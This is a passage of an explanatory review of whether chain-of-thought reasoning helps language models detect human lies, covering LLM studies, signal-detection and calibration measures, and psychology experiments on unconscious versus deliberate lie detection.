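# When extended reasoning improves or degrades language model judges of deception

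## Judging deception, reasoning before a verdict, and scoring a judge

Deception detection is the task of deciding whether a speaker or writer is lying. Jurors do it with witnesses, police officers with suspects, and travel sites with hotel reviewers. Psychologists have run experiments on how well people do it since at least 1941, and in the last few years computer scientists have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same task. Much as a person can answer on impulse or think it over, a model can output "lie" immediately or write several paragraphs of reasoning before giving its verdict. The question is whether the extra reasoning makes the model a better judge.

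There is good reason to expect that reasoning before a verdict would help a judge detect deception. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight worked examples that showed the steps of the solution before the answer, and the models then worked through new problems the same way. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the largest models solved more than twice as many as when they answered directly. This kind of written reasoning is called "chain of thought". It seems suited to detecting deception too, since a careful judge might check the story for contradictions, consider what the speaker stands to gain, and look for details that don't fit.

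The gains were narrower than the early results suggested. *To CoT or not to CoT* (2024) compared chains of thought with direct answers for 14 models on 20 datasets and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the two methods scored almost identically unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, peaks, and then falls. On the common-sense puzzles of *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped when the answer depended on social intent, but hurt on some other kinds of puzzle, where the first intuition was sometimes correct and more deliberation led away from it.

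Apart from tests of lie detection itself, the closest evidence comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, with four ordinary ones. Within each model family, the reasoning models scored higher on one test, lower on another, and had mixed results on HiToM, which asks about beliefs nested up to four deep in stories with deceptive characters. On HiToM, the share of correct answers from OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at its highest. That drop may overstate the harm from longer reasoning, because some of the failures could be answers that were cut off. The study limited output to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) wherever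 a model allowed it, and the errors of another model, DeepSeek-R1, clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly where such a limit would fall.

The reliability of the available cues may explain this mixed record. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) proposes that further reasoning helps when the judge's cues are trustworthy, and adds noise when the judge cannot tell good inferences from bad ones. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, makes a related claim about people, that deliberation improves accuracy when the content of the message is diagnostic, meaning that it differs between lies and truths. Other psychologists have argued nearly the opposite, that unconscious thought picks up lies which deliberate thought misses. If reliability is what matters, the value of reasoning should depend a good deal on the evidence available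 to the judge.

### Lies, mistakes and the material to judge

Deception here means a statement meant to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. A politician who repeats a false figure in good faith is therefore wrong but not lying, and *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* uses this distinction to separate fact-checking from lie detection. People can also lie about things no fact-checker could look up, such as their own opinions. The distinction matters for language models because they know many facts, so on a badly built test a model could score well by spotting false claims even if it could not detect lies.

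To score a judge at all, researchers need statements whose honesty they already know. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, worked with three collections that illustrate the usual ways of getting them:

- 121 video clips from real trials, with transcripts. The label follows the outcome of the trial, so a guilty verdict marks the statement as deceptive.
- 320 videos of people who describe someone they like or dislike, sometimes honestly and sometimes not, as the experimenters instruct them.
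- 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them from real guests and half from paid writers who made them up.

Each of these has flaws. Juries sometimes convict honest defendants, and people who lie on instruction have little to lose. Miah and colleagues acknowledge a subtler problem with the hotel reviews. The real ones come from travel sites and the fakes from a crowdsourcing platform, so a judge could learn to tell two groups of writers apart without learning anything about lying. Social deduction games such as Werewolf are an alternative. The rules give some players a secret role and a reason to lie about it, and anyone with the game log can check their claims against the roles.

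Most language models in this research read text, such as reviews, transcripts or game logs, though some also take sound or video. Working without video is probably less of a handicap than one would expect. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 50 experiments that varied the medium and found no significant difference in accuracy between people who read a transcript, heard a recording or watched a video with sound. Accuracy was lowest with silent video. Across the wider literature, people who judged from silent video were right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance.

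### Four ways to get a verdict out of a model

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, appends it, and starts again with the slightly longer text. Nothing it writes later can reach back and alter a token already on the page. Only what comes before a verdict can affect it, and this is why the order of reasoning and verdict matters so much in what follows. Experimenters use four arrangements:

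- Direct verdict: the model reads the statement and outputs "lie" or "truth", with no written reasoning before it.
- Reasoning first: the model writes a chain of thought and then gives the verdict.
- Explanation afterwards: the model gives the verdict and then a justification.
- A reasoning model with a larger or smaller budget: the model produces a long chain of thought by training, and the experimenter varies how much text it may or does spend on it.

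Miah and colleagues give a courtroom example in which a witness says "Ah, I don't remember" and then describes a phone call. When the model reasoned first, it worked through six numbered points, treated the vagueness as a possible but inconclusive sign of deception, noted that the timeline might suggest honesty, and concluded "deceptive". When it explained afterwards, it gave the same verdict and then listed only points against the witness. The one-sided explanation is easier to follow, but it justifies a verdict the model had already given.

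Wei and colleagues tested whether it matters if the reasoning comes before or after the answer in mathematics. When they put the chain of thought after the answer, the models did about as well as with no chain of thought. They also had the models output a row of dots instead of reasoning, which allows extra computation without any content, and that did not help either. For word problems, the improvement therefore seems to come from writing out the steps before answering.

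Two cautions apply when extending this to judgments of lies. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, but may not; *Free Energy Heuristics* points to studies in which the chain a model wrote was often not the one that produced its answer. Also, an instruction to explain afterwards appears in the prompt, before the verdict, so it can affect the verdict even though the explanation cannot. A study can therefore find a difference between direct verdicts and verdicts followed by an explanation.

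A model that judges a statement x directly draws its verdict v from the distribution P(v | x). A model that reasons first draws a chain of thought r from P(r | x), and then a verdict from P(v | x, r). Over many runs, the probability of each verdict is the sum of P(r | x) × P(v | x, r) over all possible chains, but a single run contains only one chain. If the model commits early in that chain to one reading of the statement, the spread of possible verdicts can narrow around that reading. This narrowing, called sharpening, can make the model more certain without giving it more evidence.

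Experimenters can set the reasoning budget of OpenAI's reasoning models with an effort setting. With openly available models, Gong and colleagues forced an answer by cutting the reasoning off at a chosen number of tokens and inserting the marker that ends it. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.706 on HiToM with a limit of 1,500 tokens, against 0.481 with its normal reasoning and 0.558 with reasoning switched off. Forcing an answer would also help a model that had been running out of tokens before answering. Comparing Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing separate models, because the weights stay the same, while separate models may differ in many other ways.

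### How well people do

Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, which covers 206 documents and 24,483 judges, remains the standard human baseline. In a typical study, 41 people without training or special equipment each judged 16 messages from strangers, all just under a minute long. On average, judges got 54% right, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Results varied little from study to study. Among 292 groups of judges, the best averaged 73% and the worst 31%, and three quarters scored 58% or less.

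The 54% figure is for unaided judgments of a stranger on a first encounter. Levine (2019) notes in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* that it holds for real-time judgments of equal numbers of lies and truths, when the judge can observe the speaker's manner but has no outside evidence or knowledge of motives. Human accuracy can reach around 70% with structured methods for analysing statements or questioning speakers, according to a summary by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, so 54% is not a ceiling on what people can do.

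The best-known explanation for why people miss more than half of the lies is truth-default theory. According to Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, such as an apparent motive to lie, an inconsistency, or a warning from a third party. Until then, the possibility of a lie does not come to mind. Levine first attributed the resulting truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest whether or not they are, to lazy thinking. He later came to regard it as useful, because communication could hardly work without it and, since most people are honest most of the time, it usually leads to the right belief, though it sometimes lets a lie go undetected. Experiments complicate this explanation, because asking "lie or truth?" already raises the possibility of a lie, yet judges in Levine's studies stay truth-biased even when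 he makes them suspicious. A competing account treats the bias as an informed guess that people make when nothing in the statement itself helps them decide.

### Scoring a judge

Percentage correct depends on both how well the judge tells lies from truths and how readily it answers "lie". Separating the two takes a few more measures. In the table, H is the share of lies that the judge calls lies and F is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. The last column applies each formula to the human figures above, with equal numbers of lies and truths.

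| Measure | Formula | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts / all verdicts | 54% |
| Truth accuracy | truths called truths / all truths (1 − F) | 61% |
| Lie accuracy | lies called lies / all lies (H) | 47% |
| Truth bias | statements judged honest / all statements | 57% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | z(H) − z(F) | 0.20 |
| Criterion, c | −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2 | 0.18 |

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) uses the four plain shares to show that language models are truth-biased too. With equal numbers of lies and truths, a truth bias above 50% necessarily means scoring better on truths than on lies, and vice versa.

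Sensitivity and criterion come from signal detection theory. Suppose every statement arouses some suspicion in the judge, lies arouse slightly more on average, and suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for lies and truths. The judge answers "lie" whenever suspicion passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′, and c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means the judge needs more evidence to answer "lie". The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

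For the human baseline, H is 0.47 and F is 0.39. That gives z(H) = −0.075 and z(F) = −0.279, so d′ = −0.075 + 0.279, or about 0.20, and c = 0.354 / 2, or about 0.18. A d′ of 0.20 means the two bell curves are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, so they overlap almost completely. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group of judges and got a mean of 0.24.

If the same judge becomes more suspicious and moves its threshold to the midpoint, so that c is 0, H rises to 54% and F rises to 46%. Lie accuracy has improved by seven points, but overall accuracy is still 54% and d′ is unchanged. Reasoning that only made a model more suspicious would produce the same result, so a change in lie accuracy means little without the matching change in truth accuracy. Human studies differ from one another largely in where judges set this threshold. Bond and DePaulo found that the more lies a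 group of judges caught, the fewer truths it recognised (a correlation of −0.53). Personality seems to have a similar effect. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* describes earlier work in which more trusting people showed more truth bias but no difference in accuracy.

Neither measure is usable when H or F is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. For example, H and F are both 0 for a judge that never answers "lie". Researchers either adjust such values slightly or use the plain shares instead.

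How often a judge's "lie" verdicts are right depends on the proportion of lies as well as on the judge. Most experiments use half lies and half truths, and Bond and DePaulo found that about 56% of "lie" verdicts in those experiments were right. If the baseline judge instead sees 1,000 statements of which only 5% are lies, it catches about 24 of the 50 lies and wrongly condemns about 370 of the 950 truths. Only about 6% of its accusations are then right, though its d′ and c are unchanged. For half of them to be right, with the same share of lies caught, F would have to fall from 39% to about 2.5%.

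Overall accuracy moves the other way. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* sets out the Park–Levine model, in which overall accuracy equals truth accuracy times the share of truths plus lie accuracy times the share of lies. Here that is 0.61 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.05, or about 60%. A judge that answered "truth" every time would score 95%. Accuracy on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would do in screening, where lies may be rare.

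Many judges also give a confidence level with each verdict. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 participants predictions from a fictitious lie-detecting AI and found that people departed further from the more confident predictions, especially when these were accusations. Whether stated confidence deserves any weight depends on calibration, the match between confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. A calibrated judge is right in about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. A judge is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of its verdicts that are right.

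Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Verdicts are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and the share of its verdicts that are right, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each verdict's stated confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better for both.

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and gets three right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.15. The Brier score is 0.285, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. If it had stated 60% every time, its calibration error would have been 0 and its Brier score 0.24. It would still have got four of the ten verdicts wrong, so good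 calibration does not show that a judge is good at detecting lies.

None of these scores measures manipulability, which is how far a verdict moves in response to cues or arguments that carry no evidence about the truth. A simple test is to show the judge each statement twice, once with an irrelevant addition such as a bare assurance that the speaker is honest, and count the verdicts that change. A judge with a respectable d′ on ordinary statements could still do badly on this test.

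## Experiments that allow or prevent deliberation in human lie detection

Psychologists have tested whether thinking helps people catch lies by showing the same statements to different groups of judges, asking one group to think them over and keeping another too busy to do so. Much of this work grew out of a theory that predicts thinking will hurt. The first experiments found a large difference in the direction the theory predicts, but later ones with better controls found no difference between the groups.

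### Why distraction might beat deliberation

Unconscious thought theory, which Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren proposed in 2006, distinguishes thinking about a problem while attending to it from the processing that supposedly continues while attention is on something else. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* (Moi and Shanks, 2015) describes the standard experiment. People read 12 good or bad attributes of each of four options, such as cars, and then try to choose the option with the most good attributes. Some choose immediately, some think for a while first, and some spend that time on an unrelated task. In the original studies, about 60% of the distracted people chose the best option, compared with about 25% of those who had thought about it.

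The theory's explanation is that conscious thought has little capacity, so it focuses on one or two attributes and weights them wrongly, while unconscious thought considers all of them and weights each roughly according to its importance.

Lie detection looks like a task where deliberation could hurt, because the cues are many and faint. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021) report in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* that the median difference between lies and truths was only 0.10 standard deviations in the best-known meta-analysis of cues to deception. If a judge combines k independent cues that each separate lies from truths by d standard deviations, the judge's sensitivity is d′ = d√k. With a single cue of 0.10 the judge gets about 52% right, and with 16 of them d′ reaches 0.40 and accuracy about 58%. A judge who thinks hard about two cues that don't differ between lies and truths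 stays at 50%. Deliberating judges might well rely on such cues, since most people believe that liars avert their gaze, which is not a reliable sign of lying. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* is motivated by the same concern about false cues.

Psychologists still dispute whether distraction improves decisions at all. Moi and Shanks contrast two meta-analyses. Strick and colleagues pooled 92 studies and found that distraction improved decisions by 0.22 standard deviations. Nieuwenstein and colleagues applied stricter criteria to 61 studies, 45 of which had found no significant effect. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an improvement of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.14. Their own replication with 399 people also found no significant effect. Research on decisions in general therefore gives only weak grounds for expecting distraction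 to have a large effect on lie detection.

### The original experiments

*Unconscious processes improve lie detection* (Reinhard, Greifeneder and Scharmach, 2013) reported such an improvement in five experiments. In the first, 66 judges watched eight videos, nearly four minutes long on average, of men describing an internship that was either real or made up. One group knew beforehand that some of the men might be lying and gave their verdicts right after the videos. The other two groups were told only to form an impression, and learned about the possible lies afterwards. For the next three minutes, one of these groups thought about who had lied, while the other did a word-search puzzle with nonsense words. Both then gave their verdicts.

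The distracted judges did best, and the later experiments, with 83 to 216 judges each, showed differences in the same direction. Wu, Mei and Yan (2019), in *Do Not Think Carefully?*, calculated that across all five experiments distracted judges beat judges who answered immediately by an average of 19.8 percentage points and those who deliberated by 20.0. Over the first four experiments, the advantage in d′ was about 0.6 in both comparisons.

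A gap of 20 points is very large for this field. Judges in the first experiment averaged 54.7% overall, so if the three groups were of equal size, the distracted judges would have scored about 68% and the other two groups about 48%. Most groups in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis scored 58% or lower.

The fifth experiment tested what might explain the advantage. Each of 216 judges saw one of 72 videos, and Reinhard and colleagues measured which cues correlated with the verdicts. The distracted judges' verdicts correlated with five cues: shifts of posture, pleasant facial expressions, fidgeting, vocal tension and silent pauses. Four of these were diagnostic. The verdicts of the immediate and deliberating judges each correlated with two cues, none of them diagnostic. The theory predicts this pattern, but the size of the effect is still surprising. To produce a d′ of 0.6, four independent cues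 would each have to separate lies from truths by 0.30 standard deviations, which is three times the median.

The design also makes the gap hard to interpret. Immediate judges could watch for lies from the start and the others could not, so the groups differed in more than how they thought. Excluding the immediate group for that reason leaves only the finding that distracted judges did better than deliberating ones, which could mean either that distraction helped or that deliberation hurt. Wu and colleagues add that the deliberating judges had to work from memory. After half an hour of video, they may have confused one speaker with another and so based their deliberation on inaccurate memories.

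### Two attempts to repeat the result

Moi and Shanks avoided forewarning their judges, who all believed they were in a study of how people form impressions and learned about the lies only after the last video. Random assignment determined whether they then judged immediately, after three minutes of thought, or after a three-minute word search. Because the groups had the same experience up to that point, any systematic difference between them had to come from the last stage.

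In the first experiment, 116 judges watched eight actors describe a real or invented holiday. They were right 46.6% of the time, with an average d′ of −0.16, significantly below chance. Moi and Shanks suspect that the actors were too convincing, since each recorded the true story first and could copy its manner in the false one. The second experiment had 110 new judges. Moi and Shanks hired new actors for it and told them to act out four of the cues that Reinhard's distracted judges had used. The actors fidgeted and looked pleasant when they told the truth, and shifted posture and fell silent more often when they lied. Accuracy rose to 55.8%, so the judges were detecting some difference between true and false stories, but distraction still gave them no advantage.

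Moi and Shanks had run both experiments online. Wu and colleagues moved the test into a laboratory and varied the medium, because they expected distraction to help when judges had the speaker's voice and manner to go on, but not when they had only the words. In their first study, 145 students judged ten accounts of a trip, either on video or in a synthetic voice that read out the transcript beside a photograph of the speaker. Some gave a verdict after each account. Others took in all ten and then did Sudoku puzzles for three minutes. In the second study, 140 students judged videos or written transcripts. Deliberating judges saw each statement twice and had to think hard about it during the second showing, so they did not have to rely on memory. Distracted judges saw each statement once and then did Sudoku for two minutes.

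The mean sensitivity (d′) in each condition was as follows, with a dash where the experiment had no such group.

| Experiment | Immediate | Deliberation | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moi and Shanks, experiment 1, video | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Moi and Shanks, experiment 2, video with acted cues | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Wu and colleagues, study 1, video | −0.08 | – | −0.12 |
| Wu and colleagues, study 1, synthetic voice | −0.14 | – | −0.09 |
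| Wu and colleagues, study 2, video | – | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Wu and colleagues, study 2, text | – | 0.64 | 0.37 |

None of the four experiments found a significant effect of thinking mode on d′. A non-significant result can mean too little data, so both teams also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. In Moi and Shanks's experiments, the hypothesis of no difference predicted the data between 4.7 and 5.6 times as well as the hypothesis that distraction has an effect. The latter hypothesis allowed for very large effects, and one that assumed more modest effects would have predicted the data better, lowering these ratios.

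Wu and colleagues based their alternative hypothesis on the size of Reinhard's effect. On percentage correct, the data favoured no difference by about 8 to 1 in the first study and 16 to 1 in the second. On d′, the ratios were only 2.3 to 1, which counts as weak evidence, and 3.5 to 1. These d′ ratios are probably too low, because the standard errors behind them are more than twice as large as the published standard deviations imply. With the smaller standard errors, the ratios are roughly 5 and 9 to 1.

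In a rough pooling of the replications' published means, weighted by precision, the difference in d′ between distraction and deliberation is −0.01 across three experiments, with a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.16. The difference between distraction and immediate judgment, also across three experiments, is 0.00, give or take 0.19. An advantage of 0.6 is far outside both intervals, but one of 0.1 is within them.

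Comparing people who deliberate with people who judge immediately is the closest human parallel to comparing a model's verdicts after reasoning with its direct verdicts. Only Moi and Shanks made this comparison with matched groups, and the deliberating judges scored slightly lower both times. The pooled difference is −0.14, with an interval from about −0.42 to 0.14, so these data are consistent with anything from a small benefit of deliberation to a fairly large harm.

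The one large gap in the table favours deliberation on text, but the interaction between medium and thinking mode was not significant (p = 0.12), and the deliberating judges had also read each text twice. Wu and colleagues discuss the possibility that different kinds of thinking suit different cues, and the gap would fit this if conscious thought handles words better than manner.

### Shorter clips and busier judges

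Other experimenters tried to prevent deliberation while the judge was still watching. *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?* (Albrechtsen, 2007) reports two such studies, which Albrechtsen published in a journal in 2009 with Christian Meissner and Kyle Susa. In the first, 80 judges saw either a full three-minute statement or a "thin slice" of it, made up of three five-second clips. In the second, 120 judges watched while doing a secondary task, watched normally, or had to give reasons for their verdicts. Albrechtsen concluded that intuitive judges were more accurate in both studies.

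Thin slices change the evidence as well as the time to think. Fifteen seconds of video contain very little of the story, so the judge has to rely on the speaker's manner. Street and Vadillo (2016), in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?*, argue that this shift of attention can explain Albrechtsen's result without any unconscious ability. On their account, whether thin slices raise or lower accuracy will depend on how informative the speakers' manner is. They cite a 2015 experiment in which thin slices lowered accuracy. A larger test, *The impact of thin(ner) slicing on deception detection*, assigned 262 judges to one of seven clip lengths, from five seconds to the full clip, and had them judge 12 speakers. The judges' ability to tell lies from truths did not differ significantly between lengths.

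The secondary task has a related problem, since a judge who is busy during the statement may miss parts of it. Feeley and Young (2000) also gave judges a second task while they watched, but Street and Vadillo cite the experiment as evidence that the task lowered accuracy, while Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that the task improved discrimination, so it's hard to say which side it supports. Albrechtsen's group that gave reasons is more relevant to the question of reasoning, because those judges saw the whole statement and had nothing else to do. They did poorly, which is some evidence that putting reasons into words can hurt performance, but the result comes from one experiment with ten statements.

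### Reaction times as a hidden lie detector

Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014), in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, claimed that people detect lies unconsciously even when their conscious verdicts are no better than guesses. They filmed 12 suspects in a mock theft. Half had taken $100, and all denied it. When asked directly whether the suspects were lying, the 72 students in the first experiment caught under 44% of the liars, as Pacific Standard's *Your Unconscious Mind Is Better Than You Are at Detecting Lies* reported, and the 66 judges in the second were right 49.6% of the time overall.

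Ten Brinke and colleagues then measured reaction times. The first experiment used a version of the Implicit Association Test, which infers mental associations from how quickly people sort items. In the second, a suspect's photograph flashed up for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, and then a word such as "honest" or "deceitful" appeared. Judges sorted the word under "truth" or "lie", and they were slightly faster when it matched the suspect, for example when "deceitful" followed a liar's face. Ten Brinke and colleagues concluded from these results that indirect measures detect lies more accurately than direct ones.

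Ten Brinke's team never calculated how accurate the indirect measure was. Franz and von Luxburg (2014) did so in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, using the original data, which the team had made public. In the second experiment, judges responded to matching words 4.4 milliseconds faster on average, while a typical judge's reaction times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds. Dividing the first number by the second gives a d′ of 0.03. Someone using reaction time alone to tell matches from mismatches would therefore expect to be right about 50.6% of the time.

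Franz and von Luxburg got exactly that figure when they split each judge's reaction times at the median and classified the fast ones as matches. A classifier that learned its threshold from half the trials was 49.3% accurate on the other half. Choosing the best threshold for each judge after seeing all the answers, which inflates accuracy, raised it to only 53.7%. For the first experiment, they found 51.1%.

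The 4.4-millisecond difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.03) because a significance test concerns averages, which become more precise as trials accumulate, even though each trial remains as noisy as before. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate this with babies' weights. Newborn boys weigh slightly more than girls on average, so someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right about 55% of the time. If the same person only records the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the difference between the averages will be unmistakable. An experimenter might conclude that the person has a sense of the babies' sex that the guesses don't reveal, although both results come from the same weights.

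The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* reports that ten Brinke and colleagues declined the journal's invitation to reply to Franz and von Luxburg, and said they hoped that experts in method and mathematics would take up the question. Franz and von Luxburg claim only that these data give no evidence that unconscious processing detects lies better than conscious judgment, not that unconscious processing never happens.

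### Levine's five reasons for doubt

In 2019 Timothy Levine made a general case against unconscious and indirect lie detection, giving five reasons for scepticism. Indirect methods include asking judges something other than whether the speaker is lying, such as whether the speaker seems to be thinking hard, and converting the answers into verdicts. Levine's reasons apply better to some experiments than to others.

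The best of these objections concerns incommensurate outcomes, meaning results on scales that can't be compared directly, such as percent accuracy and statistical significance. In Bond and DePaulo's data, an accuracy of only 54% is highly significant, with a t statistic of nearly 40, and amounts to an effect size of 0.41. The effect is 0.34 when judges rate honesty on a scale. It is 0.30 for judges' greater confidence about truths than about lies, which some researchers considered a promising indirect measure. Direct judgment therefore does at least as well when all three are put on a common scale. Street and Vadillo add that indirect judgments were less accurate than direct ones in roughly 80% of the studies in a later meta-analysis. These findings seriously weaken ten Brinke's claim. They don't affect Reinhard's experiments, which scored every group by the same kind of verdict and which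 Levine himself says appear to provide compelling evidence.

Levine also suspects that unusually weak control groups inflated the results of some studies. Relative to chance, ten Brinke's direct judgments had effect sizes of −0.23 and −0.01 in the two experiments, against 0.32 and 0.27 for the indirect measures. The indirect measures did better mainly because the direct judgments were so bad. Some videos are harder than others, so the fair comparison is between methods on the same videos, but doing better in that comparison doesn't make the indirect measure good. The 0.27 is the same 4.4-millisecond difference divided by the variation between judges rather than between trials. By the rough calculation above, the two comparison groups in Reinhard's first experiment would have scored about 48%, six points below the usual average. Weak controls might therefore account for some of the 20-point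 gap, but not most of it.

A third argument is that there may be no reliable signal for the unconscious to find. Levine holds that cues vary across speakers and statements, so a judge can't know in advance which will be useful. If so, conscious and unconscious judges should fail for the same reason. Moi and Shanks's second experiment partly tests this, because it included such a signal by design and judges used it. Distraction still made no difference, so the lack of a signal can't fully explain the null results.

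In their reply to Levine, subtitled "Too Soon to Give Up?", Sporer and Ulatowska object that the standard meta-analysis of cues draws almost entirely on studies from 1970 to 1997, when researchers mostly studied nonverbal behaviour. Later work on the content of statements found stronger cues. Sporer and Ulatowska cite average effects of 0.40 for children's accounts and 0.25 for adults', where trained raters applied sets of criteria to the details of each statement. Teaching judges about content improved detection with an effect size of 0.73 in eight studies, compared with 0.24 in six studies that taught nonverbal cues. They also warn that many of the underlying studies were small and may have reported their results selectively.

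This is a good answer to the claim that there is nothing to detect, but it gives little support to unconscious detection. Sporer and Ulatowska themselves say that people need intensive training, perhaps three weeks of it, to code content cues reliably, and then have to go through a transcript repeatedly or take notes. This is normally conscious, analytic work. If the best cues are in the words, deliberation by a judge who knows what to look for is probably more promising than unconscious detection.

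Levine's fourth reason is that direct detection can be much more accurate than 54%. More than two dozen experiments since 2006 have reported large improvements from approaches that use evidence, motives or the content of what people say, and nearly all of these approaches involve deliberate thought. The experiments show that careful thinking and accurate detection can occur together, but they are weaker evidence of what the thinking itself contributes, because the approaches also give the judge better information. To separate the effect of thinking from the effect of information, an experimenter would have to give all judges the same evidence and prevent some of them from thinking about it.

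The last reason follows from truth-default theory. If belief is the default, preventing thought should make judges more trusting and so raise their criterion c. The results are mixed:

- In Moi and Shanks's first experiment, c was 0.31 for immediate judges, 0.16 for distracted ones and 0.03 for those who deliberated. The gap between immediate and deliberating judges was significant. Thinking made people readier to say "lie" without making them any better at telling who was lying.
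- In their second experiment, where c averaged 0.18, thinking mode made no difference.
- In Wu and colleagues' first study, distraction raised c from 0.07 to 0.31 for the synthetic voice, but made no significant difference for video.
- In their second study there was no significant difference in either medium.

Deliberation may sometimes weaken truth bias, but four experiments don't show that it does so consistently. Moi and Shanks regard the shift in their first experiment as an anomaly.

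Levine counted five results that supported unconscious lie detection and four that disconfirmed it. The evidence is less evenly balanced than those totals suggest, because all five supportive results came from Reinhard and colleagues, while the other four came from two independent teams, one of which had corrected the main flaw in the design. Levine expects researchers to abandon the hypothesis eventually, but doubts that more experiments will settle the matter until someone can explain why the results differ.

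Sporer and Ulatowska's most useful suggestion is to distinguish indirect from unconscious detection. Asking judges whether the speaker is thinking hard directs their conscious attention to a particular cue, while giving them a puzzle takes their attention off the speaker altogether. Evidence for or against one method therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other. However, Sporer and Ulatowska agree with the critics that almost none of the distraction studies offers independent evidence that unconscious processing took place.

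### What these experiments could detect

Most of the experiments had many judges but few speakers. Sporer and Ulatowska list eight or ten statements per judge as typical, and one of Reinhard's experiments used only four. A judge who sees eight statements has to get at least seven right to be distinguishable from someone guessing. The choice of speakers also affects accuracy more than anything the experimenters did to the judges. When Wu and colleagues replaced four of their ten videos between studies, overall accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, and they think the new videos are the most likely reason. The pooled intervals given earlier allow for differences between judges but not between speakers, so they are too narrow as estimates for lies in general.

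The replications are good evidence against Reinhard's effect at its original size but poor evidence about small effects, because they had adequate statistical power only for large ones. Moi and Shanks calculated that they needed 34 judges per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.70 standard deviations, which was in the middle of the range Reinhard had found. Detecting a difference of 0.22, the effect size reported in the favourable meta-analysis of unconscious thought, would require more than 300 judges per group.

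It is also unclear how much the instructions changed the way people thought. Three minutes for eight statements is about 22 seconds each, which leaves little time to deliberate. Judges who knew about the lies in advance may have made up their minds while they watched, before the puzzle could distract them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own distracted groups. Outside lie detection, *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for* compared people told to choose quickly and spontaneously with people told to reflect, and found that a single model of the decision process could account for both. If that holds for judgments of honesty, telling people to think or not to think may change how much processing they do more than what kind.

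There has been little direct follow-up. FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. In November 2026, its entry *Unconscious processes improve lie detection* still listed only Moi and Shanks's attempt, with the outcome "failed", and omitted Wu and colleagues. No meta-analysis of the distraction experiments on lies seems to have appeared since. A registered report from 2015, whose methods were reviewed before data collection, had 155 judges watch four videos and measured their finger temperature. Wu and colleagues count it as evidence for unconscious judgment, but it did not vary how much the judges could deliberate.

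The most precise recent evidence comes from *Intuitive Judgments of Strangers Are More Popular but Not More Accurate* (2026), a preregistered experiment on impressions of strangers in general. 380 users of a quiz app watched short videos in which people introduced themselves, then answered questions about those people's habits, attitudes and abilities. Before each round, the app told them to answer either from the gut or with the head. Over 21,739 judgments of 53 people, accuracy was practically identical under the two instructions, and the 95% interval excludes a difference of more than about two percentage points. Two thirds of those who answered a follow-up question said they had preferred going with their gut. However, nobody in the videos was told to lie, and "head" answers took only 2.3 seconds longer on average.

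## Experiments that change what people deliberate about

Giving people more or less time to think made little difference to how well they caught lies. What they think about seems to matter more. Researchers have made judges distrustful, told them which cue to use, and given them claims they could check against what they already knew. Some of these changes moved accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

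### Poor judgment or weak cues

Two common explanations for why people are so bad at detecting lies are that they use the wrong cues and that good cues hardly exist. A judge who uses the wrong cues could improve by thinking about better ones, but there is little to gain from thinking harder about weak evidence.

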